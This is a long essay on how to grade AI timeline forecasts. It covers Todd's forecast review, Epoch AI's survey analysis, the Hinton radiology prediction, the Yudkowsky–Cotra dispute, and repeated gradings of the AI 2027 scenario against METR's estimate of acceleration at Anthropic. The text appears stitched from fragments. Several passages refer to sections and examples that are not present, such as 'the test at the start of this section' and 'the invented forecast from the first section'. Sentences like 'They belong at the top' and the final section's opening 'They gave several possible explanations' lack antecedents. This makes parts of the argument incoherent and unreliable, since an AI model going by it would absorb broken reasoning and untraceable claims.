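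It took 21 months. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems (Klainerman, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). By the end of November, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) listed a second, the Riemann hypothesis, among the problems resolved with substantial help from AI.

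*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports further successes among 49 open research problems collected by the makers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths questions for testing AI. By the autumn AI had solved five alone and another five with people. These ten included one of the three problems in the top category, "breakthrough".

The researchers' estimate had also moved four years further from the right date shortly before AI reached the milestone. In the previous survey, carried out in late 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the estimate for the same kind of problem was 27 years, or about 2050.

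A second group of experts did better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. This target is easier because help counts, but the forecast still puts the date for even odds years before 2054 and years after 2026.

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and expected faster progress than most people, gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. His penalty under the log score is 3.8 bits. He had thought there might be a wide gap between answering hard questions that somebody has already solved and having new ideas.

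### Eighteen months of forecasts

Maths was the most dramatic case in Todd's review, which compares forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company heads and himself with 18 months of progress. He isn't a neutral judge, since in March 2025 he published an article arguing for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. But in August 2025 he joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), so some of his forecasts were on record beside everyone else's before anyone knew the answers.

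| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
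| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems. Todd did better on the time horizon. He had predicted that it would reach six hours by the end of 2026, and he seemed to be on track.

He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. For the most part, only the heads of AI companies expected too much, and a listener could have corrected for that simply by taking "six months" to mean six to 18 months. Amodei's 90 percent forecast is at the slow end of that range, because it took about three times as long as his outer deadline if you count merged code at Anthropic.

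The company heads therefore score best on the direction criterion, even though the dates they predicted were too early. The criterion compares their forecasts with those of the experts, and they were right that the experts' forecasts were too slow.

Todd blames his misses on two mistakes. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. On a logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a benchmark score that seems stuck near zero can start climbing quickly without any change in the underlying pace.

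Todd published his review in October 2026, but many of the forecasts were for the end of the year, so any that were too high hadn't failed yet. This makes forecasters look as if they underestimated AI progress more than they did. August was likewise too early for a fair total of Cotra's ten tasks. Todd's own median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. But the timing doesn't explain the results on FrontierMath or LiveCodeBench Pro, where AI passed his end-of-2026 forecasts a year early.

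Not everything moved faster than expected. Most forecasters, including Todd, thought AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't had them.

### Forecasters who expected too much

A different group forecast results on the same maths benchmark much more accurately. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Most were junior AI professionals who followed the subject closely, and half of the 421 expected AI to outdo people at every task by 2030.

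| Measure | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (maths) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

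Their median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. Todd's forecast, made several months later, was higher than most of the LEAP panel's, but it still put AI's score below that median a full year after the date they had forecast for. So only some forecasters underestimated progress in maths.

The forecasters expected too much on SWE-bench Verified. Some had reasoned that AI companies train hard for this benchmark, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they leave the bottom of the scale. Epoch AI finds those arguments sound and is slightly puzzled that scores didn't get closer to 90%. A sceptic who expected less than the median forecast of 88% was right about the direction. But by the arithmetic above, a sceptic had to say at least 73.8% to be closer to the result than the median, so someone who said 60% was right about the direction but less accurate than the median.

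Survey respondents underestimated revenue most. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because many assumed that revenue would double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

An older tournament shows the same split between measures. Open Philanthropy paid for 111 questions about AI on Metaculus, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had been settled. The crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. These errors cancelled when Prieto pooled all the questions, and he found no overall bias. He doubted that some of the questions had much to do with AI, such as those about the world's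 top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. So the crowd's overestimate of computing shouldn't count for much against people who expected fast AI progress.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the 2060 median for advanced AI, gives stronger evidence that people expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in 2022, and 38 of its 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Their general skill didn't help them see that AI was about to speed up, although the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that they were about as accurate as the experts over all 38 questions, which also covered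 subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons.

Experts haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews the first survey in the series run by Grace and colleagues, which asked 352 researchers in 2016 about 32 milestones. It judges their forecasts "just right" overall, which fits Levermore's scores. The milestones would mostly have counted against a forecaster who spent those years insisting that researchers were far too cautious.

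### Sooner than whom?

"He was right to expect AI sooner" is an unfinished sentence. Sooner than whom? In late 2022 a reader could choose from at least five expectations, which *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* collects:

| Whose expectation | What they expected | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | AGI, by an easier definition | 2028 |
| Metaculus | AGI, by a harder definition | 2040 |
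| Cotra, revised | Transformative AI | 2040 |
| Experts in the tournament | Advanced AI | 2046 |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Advanced AI | 2060 |

Someone who predicted AGI in 2043 expected faster progress than the tournament's experts and superforecasters did, but slower progress than Metaculus and Cotra did. If AGI arrives in 2035, he will have been right about the direction relative to the first group and wrong relative to the second.

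The events in the table also differ. The superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070 in a follow-up survey, which defined it as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or something equally profound. A critic who wants to look prescient can compare himself with that number instead of their forecast of 2060.

Even the same group, asked about nearly the same event on the same day, can give very different baselines. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be better and cheaper than people at every *task*, and the combined answer was 2047. They asked others about every *occupation*, and the combined answer was 2116. The form of the question mattered too. In the version about tasks, researchers who named the year for a given probability put a 50% chance at 2040, while those who gave the probability for a given year put it at 2057. Grace and colleagues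 don't know which is more accurate.

Baselines also go out of date quickly. In December 2024, while the survey that Epoch AI analysed was still open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that 24% was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher numbers, and by January a forecaster needed no foresight to beat the earlier median.

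The LEAP panel's experts and superforecasters also raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If someone claims to have been ahead of the panel, their forecast should be compared with what the panel expected when the forecast was made.

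A usable direction claim specifies a comparison group, a question and a date. For example, a stranger can check the claim "In August 2025 he expected a higher FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 than the median LEAP expert."

### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is the best-known example of a forecaster who defended a forecast by saying its direction was right. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger marks the forecast as missed, and the ten years have now passed too.

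In 2025 Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

He has a fair case on image reading. AI has become much better at finding disease in scans since 2016, and anyone who expected it to stay useless was wrong. But his advice was about how many radiologists to train, and its direction was wrong too, since American hospitals were still struggling to hire enough of them in 2025. People who told students in 2016 that radiology was a safe career had the better forecast for the decade, regardless of their views on neural networks.

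So the defence works only for a measure he chose afterwards, when his listeners had to act on a different one. If AI eventually replaces radiologists, his forecast will look better, but a medical student who took his advice in 2016 will still have missed at least a decade of well-paid work.

### The quarrel over Open Philanthropy

Yudkowsky's complaint about Open Philanthropy is also an argument about direction. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he asked whether, before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, anyone there with real power over funding had departed from a median of more than 30 years "in the correct directions". He meant towards sooner AI and a greater chance of ruin. Yudkowsky had argued for "sooner" without publishing a date, while Cotra had published one that he thinks was far too late. Grading direction raises the question of whether he should outrank her.

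He thinks saying "I don't know" is better than giving a detailed wrong answer. In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he says his old reply to Cotra was, in summary, that neither of them knew the date, that her premises were false, and that if she insisted on hearing which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long. He accepts that it was fair to demand at least the direction of her error from him.

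A critic can reasonably say that a forecast is too long or too short without giving a better date. A customer who sees the grocer's thumb on the scales knows that the apples weigh less than the reading, even without knowing their actual weight. A funder in 2020 could have used this kind of information. If 30 years was much too long, research that would produce results in the 2040s was a poor investment.

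Others in the discussion weren't convinced that Yudkowsky's timelines had aged better than Cotra's. One commenter inferred his dates from an even-odds bet with Bryan Caplan about 2030 and a December 2022 post suggesting that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten, which points to about 2028. The commenter guessed that Cotra's equivalent date, for an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy by itself, would have been about 2056. If such an AI arrives after 2043, the midpoint between 2030 and 2056, Cotra was closer. Yudkowsky may well turn out to be closer, but in December 2025 he was already writing as if this had been settled in his favor.

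Cotra also expected AI sooner than most people did at the time. Surveys of researchers between 2017 and 2019 had put human-level AI in the 2060s. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters expected training runs to cost less than $1 billion even in 2050, while Cotra had predicted that they would reach that cost in 2025. One commenter adds that Open Philanthropy's advisers earned outsized investment returns by betting on faster AI progress than the markets expected. Cotra easily passes the direction test when compared with superforecasters, researchers or the stock market. She fails it only when compared with the small group now grading her, who expected AI even sooner.

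People also disagreed about incentives. One person wrote that nobody should reward people for "making joking predictions instead of 100-page reports". Another objected that believing somebody predicted what he did predict isn't a reward. Both have a point. A reader deciding whom to trust about AI should give Yudkowsky whatever credit he earned, whatever form his predictions took. But improving future forecasts requires people to publish numbers, and Cotra's report gave others inputs that they could measure and correct.

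The two sides were easy to compare when they gave numbers on the same question. According to the discussion, Yudkowsky had given a 16% chance to AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Paul Christiano, a researcher close to Open Philanthropy, had given 8%. AI won gold that year, so Yudkowsky's forecast scores exactly one bit better than Christiano's. This is a real but modest win for the person who said "sooner", since both thought a gold medal was unlikely.

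Some people were early and also gave dates. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, replied that in 2017 he had asked colleagues at the university's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probabilities for AGI over time. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The 2024 date has failed. But if AGI arrives in the early 2030s, most of the group will have done better than both Cotra's date and an undated "sooner".

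They belong at the top. Below them, if Cotra's estimate was too late, Yudkowsky deserves more credit than she does for seeing that, but he shouldn't outrank her as a forecaster on that alone. Her date could turn out to be too early or too late, while an undated prediction of "sooner than 2050" is correct whether AGI comes in 2027 or 2049.

The dispute over funding is harder to settle from outside. One commenter had the impression that most of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety was aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than its published reports suggested. In reply, Yudkowsky cites Open Philanthropy's contest for essays that might change its views, where he says all the money went to people arguing for longer timelines and lower risk.

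### Is it too easy to be right about direction?

Flipping a coin would get the direction right half the time. It would get five independent calls all right only one time in 32, so luck is an unlikely explanation for a forecaster who does that. But the measures in Todd's review, like Cotra's ten tasks, aren't independent, so anyone who said "faster" about all of them in early 2025 was making something closer to one call than five.

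A related problem is people who always make the same forecast. Someone who has told every audience since 1990 that AI is coming sooner than they think will look like a good forecaster if he is graded only on 2026, when he was right. A fair record has to include the years and measures where the crowd was too optimistic. On Epoch AI's list, he would be wrong about SWE-bench Verified and public concern about technology.

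Grading by direction also doesn't penalize exaggeration. Suppose AGI arrives in 2040. Someone who predicted in 2020 that it would come in 2022 would be on the correct side of Cotra's 2050 forecast, but would be off by 18 years while Cotra was off by ten. The test at the start of this section fixes this by requiring a forecast to be closer than the baseline as well as on the right side of it. That test needs a date, though, and a supporter of the direction criterion may feel that requiring one abandons the whole idea. If a claim has no date, a grader can at best record which side it was on and give it little credit.

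Hindsight is another problem, because once the result is known, a clever person can nearly always find some group whose forecast was further off than their own. LEAP guards against this by asking everyone the same questions at the same time, so the baseline is recorded before the result is known. Claims about AGI don't yet have this protection, because AGI hasn't arrived. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' date for machines outperforming people at every task fell from 2060 to 2047. Critics who had called the old date too late can point out that the experts have moved toward their view. That is some evidence for the critics, but experts can also overreact to an exciting year.

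A good record on direction may also be limited to fewer subjects than it seems. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who foresaw AI's rising capabilities had a big advantage simply because they took straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously. There are few such lines in politics, the economy and culture, and Nardo thinks the same people have done worse at forecasting those subjects.

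### What being five years early costs

The most practical complaint is that nobody can make plans based on a forecast's direction. Suppose a country has 1,000 radiologists. Each year 40 retire and 40 finish their training, which takes five years. Most doctors believe that AI won't replace radiologists for 30 years. Two forecasters disagree with them. One says it will happen in five years and the other says ten.

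The health minister believes the first forecast and stops admitting trainees at once. For five years nothing looks wrong, because people already in training keep finishing. After that, no new staff qualify, and AI isn't ready until year 10. By then, retirements have cut the workforce to 800.

Over those five years the country is short of 100 radiologists on average, or 500 radiologist-years of work. If each radiologist reads 10,000 scans a year, the shortfall is five million scans. The minister can't fix the shortage by reopening the programme in year 5, because the first new radiologists would finish in year 10, just as the machines take over.

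If she had believed the second forecaster, she would have stopped admissions in year 5 and lost nothing. Yet both forecasters get the same mark for direction, because both said "much sooner than 30 years". Ignoring both might have been better than trusting the first. She would then have admitted 200 more trainees between years 5 and 10 who finished too late to be needed. That would have been expensive and sad for them, but most patients would prefer it to the five million unread scans that came from trusting the first forecaster.

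For other plans, being late is worse than being early. Rules for dangerous AI that are ready five years early waste some officials' time, while rules that come five years late could do far more damage. If each year of being early does harm *E* and each year of being late does harm *L*, expected harm is lowest if the plan is ready when the chance that the event has happened reaches *E* / (*E* + *L*).

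Suppose being late with the rules does three times as much harm as being early. The government should then have them ready by the date when the forecast reaches a 25% chance. If closing the radiology programme too early does three times as much harm as closing it too late, the minister should aim for the 75% date. The invented forecast from the first section, which had its median in year 4, passes 25% during year 2 and reaches 75% at the end of year 8. Based on that forecast, the government should hurry with the rules and the minister should keep training radiologists for several more years. Neither could get those dates from someone who said only that AI was coming sooner than people think.

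## AI 2027 graded by date, model and direction

Few forecasts have given planners as many dates as the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that is a few months ahead of its rivals. In 2025 AI agents are impressive but unreliable. In early 2026 AI takes over much of OpenBrain's programming, and by the end of that year it makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast. AI outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027. Progress then speeds up so much that OpenBrain has superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at almost everything, before the year is over. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows down.

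The AI 2027 scenario includes so many numbers that people could start grading it within months. Their verdicts changed several times between November 2025 and November 2026.

### What the authors believed about 2027

The authors didn't think all this was more likely than not to happen by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had a median of 2028 for the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves AI. His median had been 2027 when the project began. Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) gives two reasons for keeping 2027: Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and "it would be annoying to change". The other authors had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Eli Lifland, a prize-winning forecaster on the team, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder that the story puts in March 2027.

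Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly "an 80th percentile fast scenario". Taken literally, that means a 20% chance of events moving at least that fast. Someone who held exactly that belief would score better if the date in the title proved too early, with a log penalty of 0.32 bits, than if events moved at least as fast as the scenario, with a penalty of 2.32 bits.

In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team had tried to choose what seemed most likely on the big questions, then had to fill in details they knew were unlikely. He recalled giving the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

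Writing a story one step at a time can also make its events happen too fast. Suppose it has ten steps, each most likely to take two months but averaging three, because delays can be long and no step can take less than zero time. A story built from the most likely durations lasts 20 months, while the real sequence takes 30 on average. The authors replied that they hadn't simply strung together the most likely steps, and that 2027 was itself close to the most likely year for a superhuman coder.

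### The quarrel over the title

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that AI was progressing somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*, and that he now expected AGI around 2030. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, thought the authors should rename the scenario if they now meant 2030, or at least correct it more prominently than in a footnote. Kokotajlo replied that the team's medians had been later than 2027 from the start. On 22 November the authors added a note near the top of the scenario's website to explain that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

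Krishnan had a point about the title, since the website also called the scenario the authors' "best guess". But the dispute was weak evidence against the forecast. Nobody could yet know what would happen in 2027, and Kokotajlo's median had slipped about two years, not three, from 2028 to 2030.

Newspapers made a similar mistake in early 2026, after the authors released a new forecasting model. The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* responded that some articles had compared the old modal year with the new medians. Others had taken the default forecast on the new model's website for Kokotajlo's view, although the page said that the default used Lifland's settings. Confusing the two men's forecasts alone added more than two years, since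 Lifland's median for full automation of coding was early 2032 and Kokotajlo's was late 2029.

The authors accepted some of the blame, because they hadn't reported their new mode or their old medians very prominently. To show whether a forecaster is changing his mind, a scorecard has to compare medians with medians, which is possible only if he publishes them.

### How the pace multiplier works

The authors wanted a more useful grade than "late". They estimate a **pace multiplier**, the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. A multiplier of 1 means that reality is keeping up with the story, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. A simple version of the calculation goes like this:

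1. Take a number from the scenario. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025, and in the story AI companies reach $500 billion in June, two months later.
2. See when it happened. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October, six months after publication.
3. Divide. Reality took six months to cover two months of the story, so the multiplier is about 0.33.
4. Repeat this for the other predictions, average the results, and stretch the rest of the story's calendar to match.

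AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimates that overall progress was about 0.65 times as fast as predicted. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence lasts throughout 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or December 2027 to July 2029. The authors also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and allowing for that moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

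This puts a number on the off-on-timing defence and, like Armstrong's proposal to check Kurzweil's predictions ten years late, sets a new deadline. It works only if reality is following the same path as the story, because a later deadline can't correct a prediction of something that never happens.

### The February 2026 grading

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
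| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion in late 2025 | about $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI software research | Well above its early 2025 level | About where the authors had thought it was at the start |

*AI 2027* missed most clearly on SWE-bench Verified. The best score was 72% at the time of the forecast, and *AI 2027* predicted a gain of 13 percentage points by the middle of 2025, but the actual gain was 2.5. Even at the end of the year, the best score was about 81%, still below the mid-year forecast. Participants in the survey that Epoch AI analysed also overestimated progress on this benchmark, but they underestimated revenue by about half, while *AI 2027*'s revenue forecast was only slightly too low.

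Uplift fell furthest behind, at about 17% of the predicted pace. Much of the shortfall arose because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, which left their estimate for the end of the year close to their original one for the beginning. They also had little evidence to work with. In METR's randomised trial with early 2025 tools, programmers took longer when they could use AI, while Anthropic's staff reported a median coding uplift of 2. The trial and the survey covered different programmers and different tools, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

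The overall figure of 65% depends on how you average. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. The authors therefore averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Without this grouping, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

A made-up example shows why the two methods differ so much. Suppose all seven predictions about computing have a multiplier of 1, and the other eight, two in each of four categories, have 0.5. The average by item is 0.73, but the average by category is 0.6. The authors chose to average by category because they were more certain about how much computing power companies would have than about how capable it would make AI. That seems right, and they deserve credit for choosing the method that made their forecast look worse. The takeoff would start in December 2027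 with a multiplier of 65%, August 2027 with 75% and May 2027 with 84%.

The verbal predictions were more accurate than the numerical ones. The authors judged most of them to be on pace, including the prediction that AI agents would become useful to programmers while assistants for everyday errands struggled to find users. But they admit that some were easy because they described things that were already true in April 2025. The authors also overestimated OpenBrain's lead. They had imagined three to nine months, but by early 2026 the best American companies were within about two months of each other.

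### Which curve was the forecast?

AI 2027 gets a multiplier of either 1.04 or 0.66 on time horizons, depending on which curve is compared with actual progress. The authors published a graph of how the time horizon at 80% success would grow if events moved at the scenario's speed. The graph contained an error, and a critic pointed out in 2025 that it didn't represent what their model typically produced. Actual progress scored 0.66 against the curve on that graph and 1.04 against a central run of the same model, chosen from runs in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

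Someone grading by date should use the graph, because the authors showed it to people and a forecaster who can swap in a better curve after seeing the data will rarely be wrong. The central run is better for judging whether the authors' account of progress was sound, since a mistake in drawing the graph doesn't affect that. The grades of 0.66 and 1.04 are therefore both correct, because they measure different things.

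The higher score may not last. In the central run, AI completes tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The actual figure reached three hours in April, according to Todd. Reaching 120 hours by the end of December would take more than five doublings in about eight months, or one every month and a half. That spring, Kokotajlo estimated that the time horizon was doubling every four months.

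### The August 2026 grading

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) graded the scenario again in August and put actual progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, depending on the measures and the averaging. Kokotajlo used about 75% as his single figure, and at that pace he expected full automation of coding in mid-2027. At 60%, it would come in early 2028.

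The rise from 65% reflects changes to the list of predictions as well as any acceleration. The authors dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which removed the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified. This is reasonable for measuring the current pace, since a test from the previous summer is of little use for that. But a scorecard for the original forecast should keep every prediction whose deadline has passed, as the *State of AI Report* does.

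The revenue forecast had come to look more accurate because actual revenue had grown quickly. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion, so at least one of them had $50 billion or more. AI 2027 forecasts $55 billion for its leading company at the end of 2026, and at their rate of growth, one of the two was very likely to pass that before then.

The story had started to diverge from reality. The authors thought that its section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. But in the section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives them priority for computing power, and as far as the authors could tell, nothing like that had happened. They also thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had weaker security against skilled criminals than OpenBrain has in the story. Chinese companies are about six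 months behind in the scenario, while the real gap was about four months according to an index of benchmark scores.

None of these political misses affects the pace multiplier. The part of the story about computers was running late, but some of the part about governments hadn't happened. A reader who saw only "75%" would think the whole story was running a bit late.

### How the authors' own dates moved

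The authors kept revising their forecasts while they graded the scenario. From January 2026, the forecasts were mainly about the **Automated Coder**, an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder used in the 2025 forecasts.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
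|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 (Automated Coder) | Early 2032 (Automated Coder) |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 (Automated Coder) | Mid-2030 (Automated Coder) |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (Automated Coder) | January 2030 (Automated Coder) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

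The later dates of January 2026 came with a new model. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), it predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had, in large part because the authors now expected AI to speed up AI research less in the period before it could do all the coding.

In April they moved back towards earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons, mostly about time horizons. The measured time horizons of new AI models had stayed on the fast trend of recent years, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because he was impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With a doubling time of four months, that second change alone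 moves his forecast about six months earlier, which is roughly a third of the shift in his median.

By August the authors preferred to extrapolate uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. He subtracted 1 from each figure, so that no help from AI counts as zero, and assumed that the remainder doubles every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. He then brought the date forward to November 2027, based on his fuller model and his own judgement.

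The August update also changed what the forecasts meant. The authors admitted they had never made clear whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and they had not all assumed the same thing. From then on, they based every date on the assumption that development would go as fast as technically possible. Part of any difference between the April and August medians may therefore come from the new assumption.

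### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

The largest revision came after METR staff spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, hiring and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

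METR based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year and were now gaining about 29. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR also had to guess how much of the current acceleration was due to AI, and settled on perhaps 80%. It thought other causes had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. In the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but outsiders can't check most of the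 reasoning.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the qualification "well-specified tasks". That qualification matters because much of a researcher's job is deciding what the task should be.

### Five months ahead of the scenario

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted METR's figures to compare them with *AI 2027*. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. They estimated that the scenario doesn't reach that speed until about five months later, in April 2027.

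A speed-up of 1.7 in overall progress is much bigger than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of progress to the help that researchers must be getting. (Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.)

- AI improves through more computing power and through better algorithms. If AI research assistants only speed up the algorithms, the algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
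- Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays the same, progress grows with the *square root* of labour, so going 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
- Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the new pace takes still more. Cotra's rough guess is a labour uplift of 10.

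Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. If Cotra is roughly right, the authors' August estimates were far too low. Kokotajlo's uplift of 2 and five-month doubling time imply that programmers should have been about 2.5 times as fast in November.

The result of Cotra's first step also depends heavily on METR's exact figure. In the scenario, AI software research goes 1.9 times as fast at the end of 2026. By Cotra's conversion, that would make *overall* progress about 1.45 to 1.6 times as fast, a little below the estimated 1.7. But when METR included models from every developer, it found an acceleration of 1.4 instead of 1.9. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, the speed-up is only 1.3, which puts actual progress behind the scenario instead of ahead of it. METR offers two explanations for the lower number. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent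 gains, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

### The scenario gained support when the newer model failed

Lifland and colleagues' own model had not predicted this. In August, even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7 times by November. That forecast failed within three months, for a penalty of more than 4.6 bits when scored as a yes-or-no question.

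The authors had replaced the scenario's model partly because they thought it exaggerated how much AI would speed up research early on. If METR is right, the original model was closer on that point, and the date in the title became more plausible because the authors' newer model was wrong. Someone grading only by date would count November in the team's favor, while someone grading by model would count it in favor of their 2025 work but against their 2026 work.

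They gave several possible explanations, involving both the model's inputs and its structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. They did infer that each extra point on the capabilities index must recently have been adding more uplift than before.

To repair the forecast, they kept the old model but used only the simulated runs that showed a speed-up of about 1.7 in November. They also made a simpler forecast by extending the recent trend in AI's *research taste*, the ability to pick promising experiments. In the remaining runs, AI usually had better research taste in September 2026 than in the simpler forecast. In the middle case, its taste matched that of a median human researcher.

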